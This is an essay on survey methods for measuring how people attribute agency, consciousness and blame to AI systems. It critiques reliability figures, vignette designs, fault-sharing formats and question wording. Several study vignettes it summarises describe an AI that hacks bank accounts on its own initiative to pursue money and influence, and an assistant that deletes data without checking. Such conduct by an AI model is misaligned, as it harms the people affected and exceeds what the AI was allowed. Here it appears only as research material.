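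A short scale is usually less reliable. Suppose that two items measure the same thing equally well, that each has a variance of 1, and that they correlate at r. A share r of each item's variance then reflects what the items have in common, and the remaining 1 − r is random error. Adding the two ratings doubles the common part, which multiplies its variance by four, to 4r. The errors are unrelated to each other, so their variances just add up to 2(1 − r). Reliability, R, is the common part as a share of the total:

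R = 4r / (4r + 2(1 − r)) = 2r / (1 + r)

Solving the formula for the correlation between the two items gives r = R / (2 − R), where R is the reliability. The agency items had a reliability of 0.83, which implies a correlation of about 0.71 between planning and self-control. For moral agency, 0.82 implies about 0.69. A reliability of 0.60 would imply only about 0.43. Ladak and colleagues reported Cronbach's alpha, which equals R if the two items have the same variance and is otherwise a little lower, so the real correlations may be slightly higher.

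In a two-item scale, very high reliability can mean that the second item adds little. The two experience items, pain and pleasure, had an alpha of 0.97, which means that their ratings correlated at about 0.94. A long scale can also produce high reliability. For k items with an average correlation r, reliability is R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.43, two items have a reliability of 0.60, four items 0.75 and thirteen items 0.91, even though the items are no more closely related. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a study of robots' moral decisions, used a seventeen-item scale covering pain, experience, agency and consciousness, found an alpha of 0.97 and averaged all the items into one score. But with seventeen items, an average correlation of about 0.66 is enough to produce that alpha, so respondents could still have been distinguishing agency from pain.

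### Why rocks and humans make a scale look more reliable

Reliability also depends on how much the rated things differ. Suppose people rate a single chatbot on planning and self-control. Their opinions of it vary with a standard deviation of about 17 points (a variance of 300), and each answer also contains random error with a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400). The two items then correlate at 300/700, or 0.43, and together have a reliability of 0.60.

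Now the same people rate everything from rocks to humans, and the researcher pools all the ratings. The entities' average scores have a standard deviation of 26 points, which adds 675 to the variance that the two items share. The correlation rises to 975/1375, or 0.71, and the reliability to 0.83. The questions and the error in each answer are the same as before. The items correlate more strongly because ratings on both are low for rocks and high for humans. These figures are invented, but a standard deviation of 26 points is plausible for entities whose averages run from 4 to 94.

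It is therefore worth checking how a study calculated its alpha. Ladak and colleagues give one alpha for each construct but do not say how they combined the ratings of 26 entities. If they pooled the ratings, the alpha of 0.83 is partly a result of including entities as different as rocks and humans, and the same two items could be much less consistent in a survey about one coding assistant. Dong and colleagues report an alpha of 0.92 for Banks's six morality items. Each person in their study rated only one driver, but the drivers included humans and AI systems that had made different choices, and this variation could also raise alpha.

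Liew and colleagues' respondents all rated the same kind of AI. The four agency items had a composite reliability of 0.86, but this coefficient is usually higher than alpha, so it is not directly comparable with the alpha of 0.83. Each item's correlation with the total score implies that the items correlated with each other at roughly 0.46 on average. Two such items would have a reliability of about 0.63. Both the items and the respondents differed from Ladak and colleagues', so the range of entities may explain only part of the gap in reliability.

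Pooling matters most for the two moral agency items, "How morally wrong would it be for this entity to harm a person?" and how far the entity would "deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a negative outcome". A respondent may read the first as being about how terrible it would be if a self-driving car ran someone over, and give it 90, but think Tesla is responsible and give the second 20. The average is 55, almost exactly the car's actual score, and the same as if the respondent had answered 55 to both. An alpha of 0.82 doesn't rule this out, because a plate scores low on both items and an adult human scores high on both, which could hide disagreement between the items for the car. Judgments of wrongness and blame diverged in the *Guilty Artificial Minds* experiments, so the two items are worth reporting separately for each AI system.

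How much low reliability matters depends on the survey's purpose. With some 490 people rating each entity, random errors largely cancel out, so even a crude scale can show that people see more agency in Cicero than in a Roomba. But random error weakens correlations between individuals' answers. If the true correlation between perceived agency and perceived obligation were 0.50 and both scales had a reliability of 0.60, researchers would expect to find a correlation of only 0.30. If both had a reliability of 0.83, they would expect about 0.42.

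### Choosing what to compare the AI system with

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Respondents gave a plate 9.3 out of 100 for moral agency, though few of them can have thought a plate could do wrong. Some may have answered carelessly, avoided the end of the scale or rated how bad it would be if a plate hurt somebody. Whatever the reason, 9.3 is a better baseline than 0. The Roomba's 23.2 is only about 14 points above the plate's score, so it suggests less perceived moral agency than it would on its own.

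An AI system's score is easier to interpret next to scores for animals and people, but the choice of comparison can change the conclusion readers draw. Ladak and colleagues found that Cicero had clearly less perceived agency than an ant, but not significantly less than a human toddler. Respondents must therefore have rated the ant above the toddler, which is less surprising given that half of the agency score was about self-control. The description of the ant may also have helped, since it mentioned building nests, finding food and defending the colony. A newspaper could use the same data to report either that people see less agency in Cicero than in an ant or that they see about as much as in a small child.

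For questions about duty, a human doing the same job is a more informative comparison than an ant. Dong and colleagues told respondents that the autonomous system drove as well as the experienced human driver, so that differences in ratings would be less likely to reflect a belief that one drove worse. A survey about the deleted files could include a human contractor and an ordinary backup program that each delete the same folder. Ratings of the contractor would show how strict respondents are about checking in general. If respondents said that the backup program had also failed in a duty, their answers about the AI assistant would be weak evidence that they saw it as a special kind of software.

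Having the same people rate both the AI system and the comparison entities also helps researchers account for respondents who give high numbers to everything. Ladak and colleagues allowed for such differences between raters in their statistical model. They also showed the entities in random order, so that no AI system always came straight after a rock or an adult human.

### What respondents are told the AI is

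Respondents in Ladak and colleagues' study did not know several of the AI systems, so they had to rely mostly on the image and the description. The image seems not to have mattered, since the researchers picked one of three at random for each entity and found almost no difference between them. The descriptions are more of a concern. Respondents read that AgentGPT, a program that carries out tasks on its own, could "achieve complex goals by breaking down instructions into subtasks", and then rated how well it could make plans and work towards goals. Jennie's description was about companionship and lifelike movement, and respondents rated Jennie lowest in agency and highest in experience of the AI systems. The ratings may accurately reflect what people think such systems can do, but they also partly reflect what the researchers chose to mention.

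All fourteen AI descriptions also named the company that designed the system, so some respondents may have been thinking about the company when they rated responsibility. Ladak and colleagues accept that their moral agency items do not fully separate the AI system from its owners and developers, but they concluded from an additional analysis that this was unlikely to explain their findings.

If a question is just about "AI", respondents have to supply their own example. In this study, the highest- and lowest-rated AI systems differed by almost 18 points for agency and 31 for moral agency, so two people with identical views could give very different answers if one was thinking of a Roomba and the other of a self-driving car. The general word can also change what a yes means. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey by Anthis and colleagues in which 10 percent of people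 believed that ChatGPT was sentient, and 20 percent believed that at least some existing AI systems were. The second figure can be higher because believing that any one system is sentient is enough for a yes.

The word "robot" suggests a body, which may affect some judgments more than others. Of the AI systems, respondents rated four physical machines highest in moral patiency (Jennie, the humanoid Sophia, the four-legged Spot and the Tesla) but a board-game program highest in agency. A product name is more precise, but it brings in the product's reputation, and the company may replace the underlying model while keeping the name. Liew and colleagues asked about AI chatbots in general, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples, so their results cannot show whether respondents see more agency in one chatbot than in another.

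Describing the coding assistant's observable behaviour would avoid some of these problems. Respondents could read that it writes out a list of steps before starting, can ask the customer a question and sometimes declines a request. They would then have to decide for themselves whether this amounts to planning or self-control. If they read instead that the assistant "plans its work", many would probably just repeat that when they reached the item about making plans.

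## Using scenarios and dividing blame among people and AI

Researchers can turn the description of the coding assistant into a vignette experiment by writing several versions and giving each to a different group. One group might read that the customer told the assistant to delete the folder, and another that the assistant deleted it on its own to free up space. The other details stay the same. Because the researchers assign the versions at random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and opinions of AI, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the change in the text.

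The researchers also have to decide which parties respondents will judge, and in what format. Respondents can rate each party's fault separately, say from 0 to 100, or divide 100 percent of the fault among the listed parties. Separate ratings allow someone to give both the assistant and the company 90, while dividing a fixed total means that assigning more fault to the assistant leaves less for the others.

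### Who chose the crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about one fictional crime. An AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user, Henry Brown, and the bank and its clients lose millions. Respondents in the UK and the US rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on causality, blame and foreseeability (how far the party could have foreseen the outcome).

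One experiment by Carro and Lagnado had three versions. In the misuse version, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into bank accounts. In the misalignment version, he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to commit a crime. In the last version, Brown only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI starts pursuing money and influence for its own ends. Between 52 and 56 people read each version. A later experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. In that experiment, 78 respondents read that the AI ordered the crime, and 82 read that it only asked for money.

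| What happened | Brown: causality | Brown: blame | Brown: foreseeability | AI: causality | AI: blame | AI: foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack, the AI carries it out | 82.0 | 86.8 | 81.0 | 62.2 | 47.5 | 52.0 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI decides to hack | 50.9 | 49.7 | 42.4 | 79.5 | 73.8 | 68.9 |
| Brown mentions his plans, the AI decides to get money by hacking | 48.1 | 49.4 | 41.3 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 69.4 |
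| The AI orders the hack, Brown carries it out | 84.4 | 87.1 | 75.6 | 56.3 | 57.3 | 64.8 |
| The AI asks for money, Brown decides to hack | 92.7 | 93.9 | 80.7 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 32.4 |

When Brown ordered the crime, respondents blamed him more than the AI, although the AI did the hacking. When the AI chose the crime, they blamed the AI more, and it made no detectable difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. In the misuse version, they rated the AI at 62.2 for causality but 47.5 for blame, so they seem to have thought that it did much to cause the loss but deserved less blame.

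The role swap shows that respondents blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. A human who decided to hack the bank got a blame score of 93.9, and an AI that did so got 73.8. A human who merely asked for money got 49.7, and an AI that did so got 25.9. Brown got about 87 both when giving the order and when obeying it.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy explains the pattern. A person can refuse an order, but respondents may see an AI system as controlled by whoever instructs it. They cite an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which both parties were human and respondents generally treated the one who carried out the order as the cause. The explanation is plausible, but none of the five experiments varied whether the AI could refuse. An experiment in which the AI had previously refused similar requests would test it more directly.

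The versions also differ in ways unrelated to autonomy. Brown is "a malicious user" when he orders the hack but just "a user" when he asks for money, and the AI is "rogue" only when it gives the criminal order. Respondents could assign blame from the word "malicious" alone. Carro and Lagnado also recruited the role-swap respondents separately, instead of randomly assigning people to the original or swapped roles. The role-swap respondents were about seven years older on average than those in the earlier experiment, and differences between the groups could affect the comparison.

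### Adding a developer to the story

Another experiment added the AI's developer. In the misuse version, which 81 people read, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the misalignment version, which 78 people read, the developer had not done adequate security tests. The developer's blame rating was 77.8 in the misuse version, compared with 87.5 for Brown and 49.2 for the AI. In the misalignment version, the ratings were 82.2 for the developer, 36.4 for Brown and 68.5 for the AI. The causality ratings were similar, with the developer at 77.9 for misuse and 81.8 for misalignment.

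Respondents thought the developer who had seen the test results could foresee the harm better than the one who hadn't run proper tests (80.8 versus 61.7), but blamed the two about equally. They may have believed that a developer ought to test its product, so that not knowing was no excuse. But Carro and Lagnado did not ask about obligations, so this is only a guess.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that mentioning the developer reduced ratings of the human user, Brown, but not of the AI. Brown's blame rating fell from 49.7 in the misalignment version without a developer to 36.4 in the version with one, and his causality rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. But these were also separately recruited groups, and the stories differed in other ways. The version with the developer leaves out Brown's political campaign and adds that he went grocery shopping while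 the AI worked unsupervised.

Their first experiment is a closer match because its 50 respondents read the misalignment story without a campaign or a developer. They gave Brown 45.0 for blame and 42.2 for causality. With the developer added, his blame was only 8.6 points lower and his causality rating 4.1 points lower, and neither drop is statistically significant on the published means and standard deviations. Only foreseeability fell significantly, from 38.1 to 25.1. The shopping trip presumably made Brown look worse, so the developer's actual effect could be larger. Testing whether a developer draws blame away from the user requires an experiment that adds the developer and changes nothing else.

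The evidence is stronger when the AI is split in two. In the final experiment, a language model planned the hack and a separate tool carried it out, and about 80 people read each version. In the misalignment version, the model got 69.9 for blame and the tool 79.3, while Brown got 28.2, well below the 45.0 from the first experiment. Respondents could give everyone 100, but they still rated Brown lower when there were more parties to judge. LMU Munich's *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions* describes a similar tendency in judgments of people who do wrong together: when an effect has several causes, people reduce their estimate of what each one contributed. Most legal models, by contrast, hold every member of the group fully responsible.

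### Turning ratings into shares

The same opinions can look quite different in a fixed-sum format. The table below shows the average blame ratings from the two misalignment versions as percentages of their total. The shares are only an illustration, because respondents asked to divide 100 percent might do it differently.

| | Brown | AI | Developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings, no developer | 49.7 | 73.8 | not listed | 123.5 |
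| Separate ratings, with developer | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 | 187.1 |
| As shares, no developer | 40% | 60% | not listed | 100% |
| As shares, with developer | 19% | 37% | 44% | 100% |

When the developer is added to the story, the AI's blame rating falls by about five points, which could be due to chance, but its share of the blame falls from 60 to 37 percent. A researcher who collected only shares might report that people blame the AI much less once they hear about the developer, when in fact they blame it about as much and blame the developer as well.

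Shares also don't show how much blame respondents assign in total. Someone who thinks the user and the AI were both outrageously at fault enters 50 and 50, as does someone who thinks both made a trivial mistake. However, separate ratings don't force respondents to set priorities, and a court that has to split the cost of a loss needs to know the proportions. Dividing blame therefore suits questions about who should pay how much, while separate ratings are safer for asking whether an AI system deserves blame at all.

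### Mock jurors and a party that cannot be sued

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues used the fixed-sum format to imitate a jury. Their 199 participants were US residents with at least a bachelor's degree. Before starting, they learned a definition of legally relevant fault: a careful party would not have acted this way, the harm would probably not have happened without that conduct, and the harm was foreseeable. Many people dropped out during this training, so those who remained were probably better at following instructions than an ordinary jury.

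Each participant judged two of four scenarios in which someone loses $100,000, and did so in three phases.

1. Participants said whether the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself had any fault, and divided 100 percent among the four.
2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided 100 percent among the other three.
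3. They learned legal rules that turn fault into compensation, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed who would pay what.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check in both scenarios, 69 gave the AI some fault in at least one (36.3 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 29.5 to 42.6). The proportion varied widely between scenarios.

| Scenario | What the AI did | Responses giving the AI some fault |
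|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | Reproduced parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded | 39.6% |
| Data loss | Deleted another business's records to free up space on a shared server | 37.1% |
| Fake kidnapping | Made one of several fake recordings, of which a scammer used one, nobody knew which | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | Wrote a safe diet with a warning, to which a friend added harmful advice to fast | 9.5% |

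Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two highest figures come from the scenarios in which they wrote the deploying company as a cause of the harm. The AI also did something that led to the harm in those scenarios. In the other two, nobody could show that it had contributed to the fake kidnapping, and its diet was safe. The figures therefore don't separate blame for what the AI did from blame for what its company did. Still, "a third of people blame AI" would be a misleading summary, because the answer depends so heavily on the case.

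Listing the AI alongside a company and two people may have encouraged participants to blame it, especially since they were not told until the second phase that software could not be at fault. The list did not compel them to do so, however, as most gave the AI zero both times. To measure this effect, researchers could first ask a random half of the sample an open question, such as "Who or what, if anyone, was at fault?", and count how many name the AI without prompting.

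Leaving a party off the list has a more mechanical effect, because its share of the blame must go to the others. In the fake kidnapping scenario, a scammer plays a recording of a woman's voice to her husband and gets $100,000 out of him. Many people would have put most of the fault on the scammer, but the scammer was not on the list. Participants had to divide all 100 percent among the couple, the fan who made the recordings, the AI and its company. A large share for the fan may therefore mean only that participants could not blame the scammer.

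### Whether anyone asked about the AI's obligation

Nguyen and colleagues asked their yes-or-no questions from the Path Model of Blame about the victim, the company and the user, but never about the AI. One question was whether each had an obligation to prevent the harm. In the fake kidnapping and weight-loss scenarios, the only one of these questions they asked about the company was the one on causality. The study therefore provides no direct evidence on whether participants thought the AI had a duty.

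Even for questions about the people and the company, participants had to answer from the one-line description that came with each question, rather than judge freely. In the data-loss scenario, the line about the company's obligation said that it "was not required to verify data ownership" on the server, and the correct answer was no. The researchers scored the questions as an attention check, so a participant who answered yes because they believed any such company ought to verify ownership would have lost a point.

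The researchers then tested whether these answers predicted the fault shares. They ranked parties that had caused the harm unintentionally, placing those with both an obligation and the capacity to prevent it highest, those with only one of these next, and those with neither lowest. In the second phase, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84.0 percent of 381 pairs. Shuffling each participant's three shares at random among the parties would give 57.6 percent, so the ranking captured 0.62 of the possible improvement over chance ((84.0 − 57.6) / (100 − 57.6)). The answers predicted the size of the shares much less well. Two parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other in 37.3 percent of 287 pairs, compared with 26.9 percent after shuffling, which is only 0.14 of the possible improvement.

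Obligation and capacity therefore help to explain which of two parties gets more fault, at least when the researchers have stated which party had each. They can't explain the AI's share. One participant gave the AI 65 percent in the data-loss scenario because it deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". This person may have thought that the AI neglected a duty to check, or may only have traced the loss to whatever deleted the data. Another gave the AI 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Perceived agency does not explain the AI's share either, since the average share was at most weakly related to how much agency participants saw in the AI systems they used themselves.

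Researchers could easily fix this by asking the same questions about the AI, without the line that supplies the answer, before participants divide the fault. This would show whether people who gave the AI a share of the fault also thought that it should have prevented the harm. Researchers would still need the follow-up questions about duties and excuses to interpret that "should."

### Where the AI's share goes

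When participants could no longer blame the AI, they had to reassign its share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where some of that share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. The amount of leakage they find depends on what they treat as the normal result.

In the first phase, three participants divided blame for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10 percent to the author whose novel leaked, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor who uploaded it and 15 to the AI. If the AI's share goes to the company, the company has 55 percent and the other shares stay the same. If the remaining shares keep their proportions, dividing each by 0.85, the total without the AI, raises the author's share from 10 to 11.8 percent, the company's from 40 to 47.1 and the editor's from 35 to 41.2.

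| | Victim (author) | Deployer (company) | User (editor) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Company absorbs the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | removed |
| Proportional rescaling | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | removed |
| Participant P167's new division | 10 | 55 | 35 | removed |
| Participant P099's new division | 12 | 47 | 41 | removed |
| Participant P033's new division | 25 | 30 | 45 | removed |

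P167 moved everything to the company, so nothing leaked. P099 kept the proportions the same, apart from rounding. Compared with full absorption, 2 of P099's points leaked to the author and 6 to the editor, but compared with proportional rescaling, none did. P033's answers show leakage on both measures. The company's share fell by 10 points even though there were 15 points to hand out, and the author's share more than doubled.

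Of the 97 responses that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73 percent) showed leakage when the researchers assumed that the company should absorb the AI's share. When they used proportional rescaling as the reference instead, 26 of 95 (27 percent) did. The second count excludes two responses that had given the AI all the fault, because they had no proportions to preserve. In both counts, the researchers ignored increases of up to 1 point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger.

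The 73 percent figure assumes that a company answers for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee. On that view, most of these responses blame the company too little. But the figure includes people like P099, who may have had no opinion about who inherits the AI's fault and just scaled up their earlier numbers. The 27 percent figure assumes that the AI is like a bankrupt defendant, whose unpaid share US courts usually divide among the others in proportion to their fault. It is better evidence that people actively shifted blame towards the victim or the user, but it counts only shifts away from the company, so it doesn't show which way participants moved on average.

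The order of the phases is also a problem, because every participant saw the AI on the list before it was removed, whereas a real jury never sees it there. Participants who had just assigned the AI 15 percent, and who could see their earlier answers, may have simply redistributed that 15 percent instead of judging fault again. Asking a separate group to divide the fault among three parties from the start would show how people assign blame when the AI is never offered as an option.

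The legal rules in the third phase made little difference. Some of them have a cutoff, such as a rule that a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing. Of 258 responses under such rules, 10 moved across the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had learned only rules without one. Showing respondents how their percentages would affect compensation therefore does not seem to distort how they divide fault very much, at least in hypothetical cases where nobody really pays.

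### Keeping the list the same

An earlier study, *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), varied an AI system's role without adding or removing anyone. It described a driver at a junction with poor visibility whose car had an AI warning assistant, which was switched on in some versions and off in others. Respondents always rated both the driver and the assistant, on separate scales from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower with the assistant on than with it off, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. These differences can't be due to a longer list of parties to judge, since respondents judged the same two in every version.

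Longin and colleagues then repeated the crash story with 194 new respondents and a warning device that they did not describe as AI. Switching it on did not raise the device's rating. They conclude that people share responsibility with a device only when it involves AI. The device's ratings fit this conclusion better than the driver's, which still fell by 17 points when the device was on. This drop was not significant in their main statistical model, but the confidence interval they report for it, about 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. The comparison between the AI and the ordinary device also uses separately recruited groups.

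A researcher could combine these designs to study the case of the deleted folder. Every version would mention the customer, the company and the assistant, and only one detail would change, such as whether the customer ordered the deletion or the assistant chose it. Respondents would first answer the items about duties and excuses, then rate each party's blame separately, and finally divide the cost of the loss. A random half would divide it without the assistant on the list. If the assistant's blame rating were high but the company's share of the cost barely changed when the assistant was listed, respondents would be blaming the assistant while expecting the company to pay.

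## Testing how much the answer depends on the wording

In a split-ballot experiment, everyone reads the same story and random groups answer differently worded questions about it, whereas a vignette experiment changes the story and keeps the questions the same. If the split-ballot groups give very different answers, the wording is probably the cause.

### One change at a time, and a human to compare

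Suppose a survey asks half its sample whether the AI coding assistant "should have checked" before deleting the customer's folder, and asks the other half whether it "had a duty to check", with everything else the same. If the second version also called the assistant "the software", or came after a question about the company, the researcher could not tell which change had affected the answers.

Even a clear difference between the two wordings is ambiguous, because "duty" is a stronger word than "should" and people might hesitate to say that anyone, human or AI, had a duty to check. To test this, the researcher makes the same wording change in a story where a human contractor deletes the folder, which gives four randomly assigned groups. The percentages below are invented.

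| Who deleted the folder | "Should have checked" | "Had a duty to check" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Human contractor | 90% | 85% | −5 points |

The change of wording lowers the figure for the assistant by 30 points, which is 25 points more than it lowers the figure for the contractor. That 25-point difference is specific to AI, and it would fit the suspicion that many people who say an AI system "should" do something don't mean that the system itself has a duty. If the contractor's figure had also dropped by 30 points, the experiment would have shown only that people are less willing to say "duty" than "should".

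The human comparison works badly when nearly everyone agrees about the human. If 99 percent say yes for the contractor under one wording, a wording that makes people more likely to say yes can barely raise the figure, so the effect of wording will look specific to AI when it may not be. A better test uses a case where people also disagree about the contractor, perhaps because the folder looked empty.

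### "Conscious" and "aware"

*AI is not as conscious as humans*, by Longin, Karpus, Meertens, Bahrami and Deroy (*Cognition*, October 2026), compared two words for having a mind, "conscious" and "aware". According to SciTechDaily, some participants read short scenarios about an artificial agent, and others read the same scenarios about a human. The protagonists responded more or less strongly to things around them, such as sounds or other people's emotions. Participants then rated how conscious, or how aware, the protagonist was of its surroundings. Exame's *IA pode agir como gente* (2026) reports a sample of 1,092 people in the UK across five experiments.

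Ratings of consciousness and awareness both rose with responsiveness, for humans and for AI. But participants rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. The gap in awareness ratings was much smaller, although Exame notes that humans still scored higher at the upper levels of responsiveness. Without the human protagonists for comparison, low consciousness ratings for AI could have meant that people are sparing with the word "conscious" in general.

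One explanation is that "aware" can describe what something does. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness as the abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, and a system can show all of these in its behaviour. "Conscious" more often suggests that there is something it feels like to be the system, which no description of its reactions can establish. If so, the two questions were about different properties, and participants answered both sensibly.

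The experiments did not test the words that matter for agency and obligation, so the result may not extend to them. Ratings for "decides" could follow the pattern for "aware", since people readily say that a chess program decided to give up its queen. They could also follow the pattern for "conscious" if respondents take "decides" to mean making up one's mind. The pattern for "intends" is equally uncertain and matters more, because in the Path Model of Blame the judgment that an act was intentional determines which question people ask next. A study could test each word by repeating the design, describing a human and an AI system that behave identically and making the behaviour more sophisticated in steps. If the two sets of ratings rise together, people's use of the word depends on behaviour; if the AI's ratings stay below the human's however sophisticated the behaviour, it also depends on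 what kind of thing is behaving.

Unlike all of these, "ought" does not describe a mind, so respondents can say that an AI system has a duty without thinking that it is conscious. A large gap between humans and AI for consciousness is therefore no reason to expect a large gap for obligation. In the bail study, the obligation gap was small.

### Does the language people read beforehand matter?

In an LMU Munich press release quoted by SciTechDaily, Bahrami said that companies and journalists often credit AI models with intentions or plans, and that the findings make the choice of language important. That goes a little beyond the experiment, which varied the wording of the question. Changing "conscious" to "aware" changes what respondents are being asked. The experiment didn't test whether reading many articles about AI that "thinks" changes their opinions.

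Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether the wording of articles about AI changes readers' answers. Between January and May 2026, they recruited US residents on Prolific and asked them questions about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Four groups read about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, in one of two edited versions with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Of 900 people, 815 passed a reading test, including 97 in the catastrophe group.

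Each responsibility question described a harm, and participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. In one question, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. Participants saw different but comparable scenarios before and after reading. The researchers measured how much each party's average rank changed and compared that change between the two versions of the text.

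Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means that the data are five times as probable if the style of language made no difference than if it made a difference of roughly the size the researchers had in mind. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. With both topics pooled, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three responsibility rankings. It was inconclusive for the thirteenth, whether AI will match human teachers. Within each topic, where the groups were half the size, the evidence on responsibility was patchier.

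| Responsibility of | Articles on language models | Articles on recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Favours no effect |
| The developer or deployer | Favours no effect | Favours no effect | Favours no effect |
| The AI system | Inconclusive | Favours no effect | Favours no effect |

The catastrophe articles were included to test whether a single reading could change anyone's mind. Reading them left participants with a much less positive view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a Bayes factor of about 37). The second result is weaker than it looks, because the questions on safety testing differed before and after the reading and no control group answered them without reading the articles.

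The check failed for responsibility, though. Even the catastrophe articles didn't change the rankings of users and developers, with Bayes factors of 4.8 and 3.3 in favor of no change, and the result for the AI system was inconclusive. So the study shows that its questions about society can detect a change of opinion, but not that its responsibility rankings can. A ranking can miss such a change. Somebody who goes from thinking the chatbot bears no responsibility to thinking it bears a fair amount will rank it third both times if they still hold the restaurant and the user more responsible. Separate ratings from 0 to 100 would have detected that shift.

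Hou and colleagues say that the effect may be too small for their sample to detect, or may build up over months of exposure. They also cite two earlier studies in which human-sounding or trust-related language made no overall difference to how people judged AI products. A stray "thinks" in a survey's background text therefore probably affects answers less than the facts the text conveys. Those facts can change answers considerably. In four vignette experiments with 2,702 participants, Anthis and co-authors (2025) described an AI system as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient raised the mind and moral consideration that people attributed to it more than calling it autonomous did.

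### Answer options and cut-offs

A survey's headline result also depends on the answer options and the rule for turning answers into a single figure. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 people in the US and found that 67 percent attributed some conscious experience to ChatGPT. Participants answered on a scale from 1, meaning they were absolutely confident that ChatGPT was not conscious, to 100, meaning they were absolutely confident that it was, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The other 33 percent attributed no experience to it, so the 67 percent includes everyone from those who were nearly sure that ChatGPT was not conscious to those who were certain that it was.

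A hypothetical set of 100 answers shows how much the cut-off matters. Suppose 33 people answer 1, 30 answer 10, 20 answer 30, 12 answer 55 and 5 answer 85.

| Summary of the same 100 answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Share above 1 | 67% |
| Share above 50 | 17% |
| Share above 75 | 5% |
| Average answer | 20 out of 100 |

All four summaries are correct, but they could support opposite headlines. Live Science wrote that most people believe such models have conscious experiences "just like humans", a claim that cannot be supported by 67 percent of respondents answering above the minimum. A larger survey in Poland, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, used the same 1 to 100 scale with 1,736 people and found that 74 percent attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. The similar results suggest that the finding is repeatable, but "at least minimal" still includes every answer above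 the lowest point on the scale.

Averages can give the opposite impression. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports, from experiments with 3,455 participants, that people attribute very low consciousness even to imagined future systems indistinguishable from humans. The average rating was comparable to that for an ant. This is compatible with the Polish survey, because both results would occur if most people gave a number slightly above the minimum.

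A low number on Colombatto and Fleming's scale could also mean two different things. Live Science describes the scale as measuring confidence, so 20 means "probably not conscious". The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) describes the same answers as attributing "some degree of consciousness", which would make 20 mean "slightly conscious". Someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing, and is only reluctant to rule it out, has a reason to answer 20 only if the scale measures confidence.

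The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports June 2026 results that seem to suggest the opposite. Noble Predictive Insights, a polling company, surveyed 2,585 people, and 77 percent of registered voters said that AI should "always be treated as a tool controlled by humans". Another 11 percent said that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12 percent were not sure. The table lists these figures beside two from *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which reports the US survey by Anthis and colleagues in which one person in ten thought that ChatGPT was sentient.

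| Question | Answer options | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT capable of conscious experience? | 1 to 100 | Everyone above the bottom of the scale | 67% |
| Is ChatGPT sentient? | Yes, not sure, no | People who said yes | 10% |
| How should society treat AI? | A tool under human control; eventual rights or personhood; not sure | People who chose rights or personhood | 11% |
| Should sentient AI have legal rights? | Degrees of agreement and disagreement | People who agreed to any degree | 38% |

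The 67 and 77 percent are compatible because the first is about what ChatGPT is like now and the second is about how people should treat AI. The same person can give ChatGPT a 15 for consciousness and choose "tool". The gap between 67 and 10 percent is more instructive because both figures are about whether ChatGPT has an inner life. The surveys used different samples and different words ("conscious" and "sentient"), but the answer options probably account for much of the gap. Someone with a slight doubt could answer "not sure" in one survey, while in the other they would express that doubt as a number above 1 and be counted as attributing experience to ChatGPT.

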